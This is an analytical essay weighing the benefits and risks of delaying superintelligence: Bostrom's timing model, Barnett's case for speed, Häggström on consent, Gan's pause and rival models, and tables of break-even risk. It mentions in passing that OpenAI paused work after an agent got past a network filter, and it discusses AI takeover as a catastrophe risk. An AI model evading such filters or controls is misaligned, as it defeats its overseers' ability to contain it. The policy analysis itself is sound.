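Slow trials matter a great deal to someone who counts only the next ten years. Nearly everyone alive today will probably survive that decade, so even a perfect cure for everything would add few life-years, while a catastrophe would take away nearly all the years they would otherwise have lived in that time. At the actual death rate, if a successful launch cut deaths to the level of 20-year-olds on its first day, the break-even risk of catastrophe over the decade would be about 3%. If the treatments took seven and a half years to arrive, it would be about 0.2%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on the years people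 would live after that decade.

### Medical progress without superintelligence

Waiting for AGI does less harm to people alive today if medicine improves without it, as Bostrom accepts. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without AGI. They could then wait 50 years to launch AGI with no greater risk of dying in the meantime than they now face over ten years. Safety research during those 50 years could reduce the danger of launching AGI to a very low level.

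He also tries an extreme case in which death rates fall to those of 20-year-olds as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. If AGI is available now and the risk is 80%, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 years to 8.9, or to 22.5 if he also halves the discount rate to 1.5%. If the risk is 50%, the best pause lengthens only from 4.1 years to 6.3 at either discount rate, because safety research in his model is so slow after that.

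Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. This is a gap, because his argument depends heavily on what happens to people who wait. He thinks such progress is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, and that medicine is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly because new treatments must go through trials. Trials would also delay many of the treatments that a superintelligence invented, unless it found a way to shorten the trials.

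He expects that if death rates change suddenly when AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise, because nearly capable systems might help people make biological weapons or provoke a war. If AGI were available now and carried a 20% risk, a doubling of death rates would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. The dangers of nearly capable systems are a reason not to hurry towards building them, but once they exist, the same dangers are a reason to move on quickly to a superintelligence that could defend against them, provided it is safe enough.

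### Could the launch date keep moving?

Another problem with a rule that considers only living people is that it might lead to repeated delays if each generation makes the decision afresh. Old people have the most to gain from an early launch, but some of them will die during the delay, and the babies who replace them in the population can wait longer.

If the risk falls steadily, the postponement is limited. Suppose people plan today to launch in 16 years, when the risk will be about 9%. By then the population will include millions of children, and its overall death rate might be 0.9% a year instead of the 1.1% for people alive today. The risk threshold for the whole population would then be about 7%, so people would wait roughly two more years. If safety research stopped making progress, the same rule would favour launching immediately, because waiting would no longer reduce the risk.

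Delay could last much longer if the people in charge do not represent the whole population. Bostrom argues that leaders who are neither very old nor very sick may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and that by then similar people will have replaced them. Leaders might also keep postponing a step they have already decided to take, like a swimmer hesitating to get into cold water, because people dread an immediate shock much more than a distant one. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad control over the date.

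## Whose interests should the decision count, and is consent needed?

Bostrom calculated his launch dates by counting only people alive today. Also counting people who may never be born gives a very different answer, as he showed more than twenty years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003). That paper compares two ethical views. On the person-affecting view, human extinction is bad because it harms people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, it is also bad because it prevents countless later lives that could have gone well.

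### Astronomical waste

Bostrom argued against making speed the priority in developing technology. He concluded that whether humanity settles other stars matters far more than when, even though delay would prevent many people from ever living. If ten billion people could live around each of the roughly ten trillion stars in our galactic supercluster, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay technology only by years or decades.

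Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. The first ten million are 1% of that total, so losing them is as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing everything. A standard utilitarian, who wants the most total wellbeing, should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to cut existential risk (the risk that intelligent life from Earth is wiped out or its prospects are permanently ruined) by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion.

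*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) includes threats to humanity other than AGI, so a utilitarian in the model shouldn't necessarily wait for perfect safety. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept much higher risks.

Bostrom's 2003 answer was less clear on the person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person then alive, a loss he thought comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But if living people had even a 1% chance of surviving long enough to share in the settlement of space, they might gain so much that they should want speed as well as safety. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe.

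*Optimal Timing* works out that second calculation in detail. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but that this work "might never get done".

### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on effective altruism forums, gives living people much more weight. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argues that benefits such as a cure for ageing are comparable in importance to existential risks. He says a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including his readers' parents, by delaying medical progress.

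His argument depends on the risk being fairly low. He accepts that someone who puts the chance of extinction above about 50% should want a delay, but thinks anyone who puts it below about 15% has good personal reasons to prefer speed. This favours speed more than Bostrom's timing model with the actual death rate, in which a 10% risk could justify waiting four or five years.

Barnett also thinks we know too little about the very distant future to base policy on it. If 10²³ possible people count as much as those alive, the interests of the living become negligible, and he rejects any ethical view with that result. He gives some weight both to the view that focuses on people alive today and to the view that also counts future people. He finds the case for speed strong on the first and the case for delay weak on the second, so he favours acceleration with adequate safety measures.

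Barnett's critics reply that extinction is one of the few events whose distant effects are easy to predict. Nobody knows what politics will be like in a thousand years, but if everyone dies in 2035, there will be no humans then. Barnett answers that other beings might exist.

### If AI replaced humanity

In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett contrasts AI with an asteroid that destroys all complex life and leaves nothing of value. AIs that killed or overpowered humanity might go on to build their own civilisation, and a utilitarian who cares equally about all conscious beings should count its members too. Barnett thinks people who ignore this give humans special importance just for being human. He still regards the death of everyone now alive as a terrible outcome for them.

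The AIs' goals wouldn't have to seem worthwhile to us to matter morally. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett points out that people get real satisfaction from things like luxury watches. He thinks satisfying a conscious AI's wish to make paperclips could matter morally too.

Critics reply that the AIs might not be conscious. They also argue that the AIs would probably not share human values, and so would use the universe badly by human standards. Some think that most of the good in the distant future would come from people deliberately trying to do good, and that the AIs may have no such aim. Others would value humanity's survival even if an AI civilisation were just as happy. Barnett answers that the AIs might equally turn out better than humans, and that without evidence people should suspend judgement.

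The impersonal case for delay holds unless an AI civilisation would be worth nearly as much as a human one. If it were worth half as much on average, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about five million years. Barnett's argument requires AI civilisations to be worth about as much as human ones on average, or more, and nobody has good evidence for or against this. Even if he is right, the impersonal view gives little reason to hurry, because a year's delay would lose only about a billionth of a billion-year future.

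### What living people care about

Living people may care about future people even when the calculation leaves future people out. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but still lived happily to old age, nothing bad would have happened by a standard that counts only the wellbeing of existing people. Most politicians, and most other people, would presumably call it a catastrophe.

The strength of this concern is disputed. Barnett, posting as MatthewJBar, cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest way did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Most did, however, when asked to imagine a very good long-term future. Barnett also points to falling birth rates. Bostrom adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on later generations, whom they often leave with large debts. But governments don't ignore those generations completely, since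 they plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom's model misses what people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he expects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a good chance of living to 1,000, they would ask what you had been smoking. He is also angry that Bostrom can disown the conclusion by pointing out that he considered only the person-affecting view. Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as general support for acceleration. Bostrom called that plausible, and said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more complex one.

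Another critic based an objection on a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also mean the expected share of people who die. The 97% limit then applies to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would find the deal horrifying. For anyone who cares at all about later generations, a 97% chance of killing everybody is even worse, because the first deal would leave nearly 250 million survivors who could have descendants.

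Bostrom replied that his 97% limit is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and doesn't settle what risk is acceptable. He built other models because the simple one leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

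This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% risk, but the comparison also applies to his more careful models. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his basic timing model is when the risk is about 19%, which is equivalent in expected deaths to killing 1.6 billion people. His distinction between killing and allowing people to die is also weaker for those who would launch the system, because launching it is an act.

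### Asking permission

People also disagree about whether delaying a cure harms patients or only fails to help them. Barnett calls it a harm. A critic replied that nobody would sue a scientist who retired a year before finding a cure, though they would sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer. Barnett answered that a government that blocks AI progress is more like someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. A legally enforced pause resembles the gunman more than the retired scientist, because it stops people who want to keep working. But AI developers might also resemble the factory, because they expose other people to danger.

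In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge with you and your two closest relatives in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström says the leading AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people they may be putting at risk. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, so the example is more useful for judging whether permission is needed than how much risk is reasonable.

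In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may refuse. If each of eight billion people had that right, one refusal would stop AI development, and the same rule would have prevented much of the technology that made people richer. Under any weaker rule, some people would bear the risk without agreeing to it. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population" as a minimum, and complains that Bostrom wrote "not a word about consent".

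In response to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. In his surgery comparison, the patient still makes the final decision. He also doubts that whoever ends up deciding about AI will have much legitimacy, so he thinks it is more useful to ask how to influence them.

Häggström's standard would be hard to meet. No institution can hold a world vote, and an American election would include only about 4% of humanity. A majority could also vote to risk the lives of people who voted against it. If the majority refused, some sick people who were willing to take the risk would die waiting for treatments. Still, a vote would give ordinary people some say in a decision that a few companies and governments now make.

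Häggström also warns against applying an acceptable level of risk to each new model separately, because the risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. If developers instead took a 2% risk with every new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

### Conflicts among the living

Applying Bostrom's timing rule to one person at a time shows how much living people's interests differ. The table assumes that a 50-year-old has a 0.4% chance of dying within a year, and that this chance doubles with every eight years of age but is never below 0.07%. It also assumes that a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 more years of life on average, and that the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

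| Age today | Best launch date for that person | Risk of extinction at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | In 28 years | 2.5% |
| 50 | In 14 years | 11% |
| 80 | In 2.5 years | 38% |

If developers waited 14 years, nearly four in five of today's 80-year-olds would die before the launch. If they launched after two and a half years, today's 20-year-olds would face a 38% chance of death for cures that most of them could have waited decades to get. Family ties reduce this conflict between old and young without clearly favouring either side. Bostrom points out that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

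A successful launch might also improve the lives of people who are poor or in bad health far more than the lives of people who are already comfortable. Bostrom says that poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap in remaining life expectancy with rich countries but do not close it, so their people still have less time to wait on average. But the poor gain from speed only if the benefits reach them, and even Amodei expects the poorest countries to miss about half of the health benefits at first.

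Some ethicists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. It usually favours an earlier launch, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and the old and sick are more likely to die before a later one. Suppose a tenth of the population has a 5% chance of dying each year and the rest have a 0.3% chance. If everyone counts equally and safety research cuts the risk of launching by a tenth each year, people should launch when that risk falls to about 6%. If the most vulnerable tenth count double, they should launch at about 9%, almost four years sooner.

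This assumes that the old are worse off because they have less time left. One could argue instead that the young are worse off because they have had less life so far. Bostrom rejects this with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and the only dose would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it, which suggests comparing people's total lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people ever will. In those countries, at least, comparing total lifespans also favours an earlier launch.

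The "full cup" view has the opposite effect. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. Under the table's assumptions, a 20-year-old can already expect to live about 47 of the 50 years before turning 70, and a successful launch would raise that to about 49. If only those years count, a launch is worth at most about a 4% risk of extinction to a 20-year-old, compared with about 96% if every later year counts as well. The young would also have the stronger claim to help, since the old have already had their full share. The best launch date would then be much later, though a large improvement in quality of life would still be a reason to launch.

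Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If superintelligence could restore an 80-year-old's health and friends, he sees no reason why her next years should matter less than earlier ones. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients valued their time. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living even when they are ill, but it did not measure how much risk they would want their grandchildren to run so that they could live longer.

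## Can dangerous AI be slowed without slowing medicine?

The conflict between old and young would mostly disappear if developers could slow the most dangerous AI without slowing medicine. Some people think they can, arguing that patients benefit mostly from narrow systems and existing models. Others expect general-purpose models to do a growing share of medical research, so slowing them would also slow cures.

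### Which AI do patients need?

In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026), the journalist Jerusalem Demsas points out that AI leaders mean different things when they promise a cure for cancer. Demis Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold that help scientists design drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI tells the story of a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine, after ChatGPT helped him find the right people, machines and techniques. Amodei is counting on recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one until the latest can solve almost anything. A pause in frontier AI would stop recursive self-improvement, but AlphaFold and ChatGPT would still be available.

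Better use of existing tools could save many people. When doctors find breast cancer before it spreads, nearly all the women are alive five years later, compared with about a third of women whose cancer has already spread. That gap exaggerates the benefit of screening, because the five years are counted from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis improves the survival figure even if the woman lives no longer. Hepatitis C is a clearer case. According to figures cited in Demsas's notes, drugs cure about 95% of the patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment.

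Demsas debated the question with Kelsey Piper, who had imagined hundreds of millions of automated medical researchers in a 2023 essay. Piper now doubts that AI will do much for cancer research. She thinks language models are good at tasks where somebody can check the answer, which isn't possible for many tasks in cancer research. If she is right, a pause would harm cancer patients less than she implied in her essay.

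However, some scientists already depend on general models. *AI #175*, a July 2026 issue of the blogger Zvi's newsletter, reports one view that exploratory science with AI takes off only at about the level of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. On that view, a pause at the start of 2026 would have denied scientists a valuable tool. General models may also shorten clinical trials, the slowest part of drug development. Novo Nordisk has used Claude to cut the paperwork for trials.

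If AI development paused now, scientists would keep all of these models and lose only future improvements. Because clinical trials are slow, few discoveries that depend on those improvements would reach patients within ten years. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, argues instead for building specialised models and spreading the AI that already exists. The trade-off is much sharper for anyone who shares Amodei's hopes, because he expects cures to come from recursive self-improvement, which is also what most worries people who want a pause.

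### Slowing some kinds of AI and not others

Several proposals would leave existing models running. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run finished ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) that this could stop frontier training for about ten years while people continued using today's models. A clinic could keep its AI assistant, but medical researchers who wanted to train a new narrow model would presumably have to rely on older chips, many of which might not last ten years.

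Other proposals would limit the use of AI to develop AI. *Open Thread 462*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports capping the speed of automated AI research in California, which the state's plan lists only as a vague possibility. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use models about nine months out of date for their own AI research. Under either rule, a biologist could in principle use a newer model than the company's own AI researchers do.

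Delaying public releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, does the reverse. Capabilities keep growing inside the company while doctors and scientists wait.

### What a pause could buy and cost

The economist Li Gan puts numbers on the choice in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model follows a company from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, which here means that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. In simplified notation, the hazard rate is

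$$\lambda = (h + k v)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the monthly danger of running a model of a given capability, $k$ is the danger of each further gain in capability, $v$ is the speed of those gains, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down reduces $v$ but adds months of exposure to $h$, so delay makes people safer only if the company uses the time to build up $S$. Adding about 0.7 to $S$ halves all later danger.

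Under the policy Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months and builds no stronger AI. It then repeats the original development path a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much and can match the original pace with an eighth of it instead of half, using the rest for safety research. This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's central case.

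Customers get nothing for 30 months, yet they lose only 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of computing power, which makes services at the end worth about 32 times as much as at the start. About 85% of the value would therefore come in the last 30 months even if the models never improved. Total value over five years is a poor measure of harm to patients, because someone who dies in month 20 gains nothing from better services in month 50.

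However, the company doesn't have to cut off its customers. The table shows how quickly safety knowledge grows in Gan's model under different uses of computing power, at equal productivity.

| Use of computing power | Customers | Building stronger models | Safety research | Speed of safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 45% | 50% | 5% | 1 |
| Pause, everything to customers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
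| Pause, research chips moved to safety | 45% | 0% | 55% | 2.2 |
| Pause, everything to safety | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.7 |

A company that added the chips serving its customers to its research chips would learn only about a quarter faster. If it kept serving customers, it could learn in about 15 months what it would otherwise learn in 12, and clinics could use its models throughout. The extra three months might matter if a rival were close behind.

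These results depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, and an estimate that strict risk limits would cut that risk to about 40%. Gan treated those limits as a 12-month pause and worked out how productive safety research must be to achieve that reduction. The model's conclusion that pausing works is therefore partly built into its inputs. Gan notes that the median risk estimate in surveys of AI researchers is only 5–10%. If the full-speed risk were 10%, the same policy would reduce it to about 0.6%.

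Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central case assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk below Gan's limit without delaying development by more than a year. Amodei thinks today's models make safety research much more productive, but *AI #194*, a later issue of Zvi's newsletter, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

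### If two rivals pause together

A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a rival country that is six months behind. The rival makes about four-fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so it slows as the gap closes and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the risk falls to 27%. The leader could cut it to 29% by pausing alone, but a longer pause would let the rival overtake it.

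A 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% risk if the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely built the most advanced AI. The risk is 79% if the other country still has to complete its own development with less safety research. So the benefit of a long joint pause depends almost entirely on how well the first country's AI can protect the rest of the world.

Each country is also tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating without being stopped, and 1.0 from an open race. A 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. With that chance of getting caught, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

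Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could catch up faster. A rival would need 12 months at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have to find cheats sooner, which costs more. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out any agreement. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so these dates illustrate how an agreement might weaken rather than predict when one would collapse. The AI Futures Project's own plan calls for a five-year pause.

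### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including that development continues elsewhere under less careful people. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that leading companies can take precautions because they are ahead, so if they paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, which was advertising for engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

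ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* replies that Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow. A slower American industry would give them less to copy, so limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not erase it. This fits Gan's model, with the complication that rules slowing the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous stretch can let the rival catch up there. That would raise the risk to the world even as the leader's own risk fell.

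A pause might also exempt national security and push AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders could see it. Inspections of every large data centre would reduce that danger, but Bostrom fears that a system strict enough to enforce a worldwide ban could become oppressive or make the ban permanent.

Chips could pile up during a pause and make progress very fast afterwards. In Gan's model, a company that resumed after a year with its usual share of chips would at first develop AI twice as fast as before. The extra chips would also let a company that kept to the old pace spend far more on safety, so the danger comes from ending the pause without a speed limit. The pseudonymous writer yams objects in *yams s shortform* that AI progress has greatly accelerated chip production. If so, slower AI would also mean fewer chips.

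Timing is also difficult. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a danger in the late pause that Bostrom prefers. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he thinks a company that built very powerful AI and then held it back might well have it stolen. He wants to pause the development of better algorithms until companies' security and safety research are ready.

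The worst outcome for people alive today might be a permanent pause. wolajacy, who expects a pause to become an AI winter, points out that investors panic easily, as they did in November over a crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia. Katja Grace, who expects development to restart, argues that "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating", because badly designed rules mostly just slow development. Her argument is convincing if the risk of catastrophe is several per cent and development does restart, but a permanent halt could deprive people alive today of whatever extra years superintelligence would have given them.

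### The companies' pauses in 2026

The companies' own pauses are a small test of these arguments. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got past a network filter. This second pause came within weeks of the first, so two weeks had evidently not been enough to fix the problem.

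Customers seem to have lost little from the pause. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the held-back run resumed. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. But *AI #196*, Zvi's Thanksgiving issue, records that OpenAI had since released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, so customers probably waited no more than two months longer for a new flagship model, a short delay compared with the length of drug trials. Investment continued during that time, though a pause of weeks is weak evidence of what would happen after a pause of years.

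A government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for a few weeks in the summer. Scientists who relied on it lost access at once, whereas the companies' pauses mainly affected models that customers did not yet have. Zvi complained that American officials had acted on a misunderstanding and could now demand the same of any model at 90 minutes' notice.

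## Do published estimates count both gains and harms?

The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show how many deaths a year's delay would cause or prevent. Any figure is therefore an estimate, and it can favour speed or caution simply because it omits some gains or harms.

The table covers seven estimates, including those by Piper, Bostrom and Gan discussed above. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weigh faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) quantifies his case for faster development. The last row is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimates the effect of delaying AGI by one day. "Yes" means that the estimate includes a number for the item, "words" means that the author mentions the item without a number, and a dash means that it plays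 no evident part.

| Estimate | Medicine | Trials and diffusion | Income | Job loss | Accidents | Misuse | War | Catastrophe | Safety gained by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | Yes | – | Words | – | – | – | – | Words | Words |
| Bostrom | Yes | Words | Yes, as quality of life | – | – | Yes, with war | Yes, with misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Jones | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
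| Barnett | Yes | Words | Words | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Gan | – | – | Yes, as AI services | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Forum post | Words | – | Words | – | – | – | – | Yes | Words |

Every author considers catastrophe, but none quantifies the harm from job loss or accidents. Only Bostrom allows for misuse and war, in a variant of his model where everyone's death rate doubles once AGI is possible, an increase he chose for illustration.

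In the near term, the most important factor missing from the published estimates is the time that trials and diffusion take. This lag hardly affects Bostrom's answer over whole lifetimes, but over ten years it can reduce the deaths caused by a one-year delay in AI development from millions to about 80,000. Readers raised the point in comments on Piper's *The Costs of Caution*, and one replied that 100 million AI workers could have planned the manufacturing of Covid vaccines and trained the staff.

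Barnett also acknowledges the lag. In a comment on his own essay, he argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. Yet he writes that a decade's delay would mean "nearly a billion" deaths that AI might have prevented. At today's rate, about 620 million people die in a decade, so his figure is too high even if AI prevented every death from its first day.

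Including or leaving out one kind of gain or harm can change an estimate greatly. Jones assumes AI raises growth to 10% a year. People for whom extra income quickly loses its value would then accept at most a 2% risk of extinction, or about 25% if AI also halved death rates. *The Economics of p(doom)* leaves out medicine and concludes that cutting the risk is worth paying for even if the risk is low.

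### The price of one day

The forum post has the opposite gap. It starts from an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that another $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, which is $10,000 a life, or roughly 50 cents per day of life. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, delaying it by a day gives each of ten billion people a 10% chance of living one more day. That is a billion expected life-days, which would cost $0.5 billion to buy through charities. The calculation holds even if the delay doesn't make AGI any safer, since people whom AGI was going to kill would still live a day longer.

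The author treats what people lose by waiting as negligible, arguing that AGI would have to be extremely powerful and extremely well aligned to double the value of life. But the improvement would not have to be that large. On these odds, AGI goes well nine times in ten, and in those cases a day's delay deprives everyone of a day of the better life. If that life is more than about 11% better than the present one, the delay does more harm than good.

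Delaying AI medicine by a day could lose far fewer life-years than the delay gains, or far more. With today's 8.2 billion people, the delay gains about 2.2 million life-years. About 170,000 people die during the extra day. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths and given each person saved 20 more years, the expected loss is about 300,000 life-years, a seventh of the gain. If it would have prevented all of them and given each person Bostrom's 1,400 years, the expected loss is about 95 times the gain. An AI able to kill everyone would probably be very good at medicine, so the author can't safely assume the smaller loss.

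The price is doubtful too. One commenter objected that 50 cents reflects the cheapest charities, whereas rich countries often spend thousands of dollars to postpone a death by a day. The commenter also doubted that any existing project could achieve a day's delay with $500 million.

### Adding the two sides together

A fuller estimate has to put the gains and the harms in the same units. Let $B$ be the number of deaths that a one-year delay causes by postponing AI's benefits, $H$ the number it prevents by avoiding harms short of extinction, and $N$ the number of people alive. The delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than

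$$r^* = \frac{B - H}{N}$$

In the first example of a delay, AI prevents a growing share of deaths, reaching 10% after ten years, and $B$ is 5.9 million. With $H$ set to zero for now, $r^*$ is 5.9 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points. This treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. According to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones, a total utilitarian planner in his model does the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that, because nobody would be left to have descendants, should accept a delay for an even smaller reduction in risk.

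The last column of the table gives life-years, on the assumption that the average person would lose 40 years to extinction and that each patient who dies because of the delay would otherwise have lived ten more.

| AI's medical effect | Extra deaths from a one-year delay, within ten years | Break-even fall in extinction risk, counting deaths | Counting life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in two years, trials as slow as now | 0.08 million | 0.001 points | 0.0002 points |
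| Prevents 1% of deaths by year ten | 0.6 million | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Prevents 10% | 5.9 million | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Prevents 50% | 29 million | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Prevents all deaths | 59 million | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Counting life-years favours delay here because new treatments mostly help old people. If each patient would have gained 40 years, the two columns would match. If each would have gained 1,400 years and extinction still took only 40 years from each person, the break-even in the 10% row would rise to 2.5 points. But if AI can give people 1,400 years, extinction would take those years from everyone else too, which brings the figure back towards 0.07.

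On these figures, if the risk of extinction is put at 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 9.93% or less. If a year of safety research cuts the risk by a tenth, the delay is worthwhile whenever the risk starts above about 0.7%. If the risk starts below 0.07%, even eliminating it would not justify the delay.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI development that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The first delay would avoid about 820 million expected deaths, far more than it could cause, and the second would avoid about 82 million. If AI eventually prevents 10% of deaths, a ten-year delay would cause 62 million deaths in the long run, so on deaths alone Barnett should accept it. He is right to refuse only if AI would prevent more than about 13% of deaths.

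Other people have said in online debates how much existential risk they would accept to avoid delay. One would accept about 0.1 percentage points to avoid a year's delay, but only 0.002 points if deaths were the only cost of waiting. Another thought the common-sense figure was closer to one point than to 0.1. A risk of 0.002 points is about 160,000 expected deaths, so the first person must value something besides the number of people who die, such as later generations.

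Gan writes that "choosing a duration needs delay costs as well as risk" but doesn't supply the delay costs, so the break-even figures can be used instead. In Gan's model of two rival countries, a joint pause of two years leaves a 6.7% risk of catastrophe, three years leave 2.3% and four years leave 1.5%. If the catastrophe kills everyone, the third year avoids about 360 million expected deaths and the fourth about 66 million. If each year of delay leads to 5.9 million deaths, both years save lives on balance. If AI would prevent every death, each year of delay leads to about 60 million deaths, and the fourth year saves only slightly more lives than it loses. These risk figures rest on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country has finished safely.

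### If AI cannot cause extinction

Some readers will think extinction too unlikely to include. Then $r^*$ drops out, and a delay saves lives only if $H$ is larger than $B$. The next table uses the rough figures from earlier sections and assumes a one-year delay removes one year of each danger. For jobs, it assumes companies take six years instead of five to halve the number of positions. It counts 40 life-years as one death. The row for AI accidents is a guess because nobody has a usable count of those deaths.

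| Harm | Deaths avoided, milder assumptions | Deaths avoided, harsher assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 9,000 (ten million workers in affected jobs) | 94,000 (100 million workers) |
| Accidents | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Data-centre pollution | 100 | 900 |
| Misuse | 1,000 (0.1-point chance of an epidemic that kills a million) | 200,000 (one-point chance of one that kills 20 million) |
| War | 10,000 (0.1-point chance of a war that kills ten million) | 5 million (0.1-point chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion) |
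| Total | about 21,000 | about 5.4 million |

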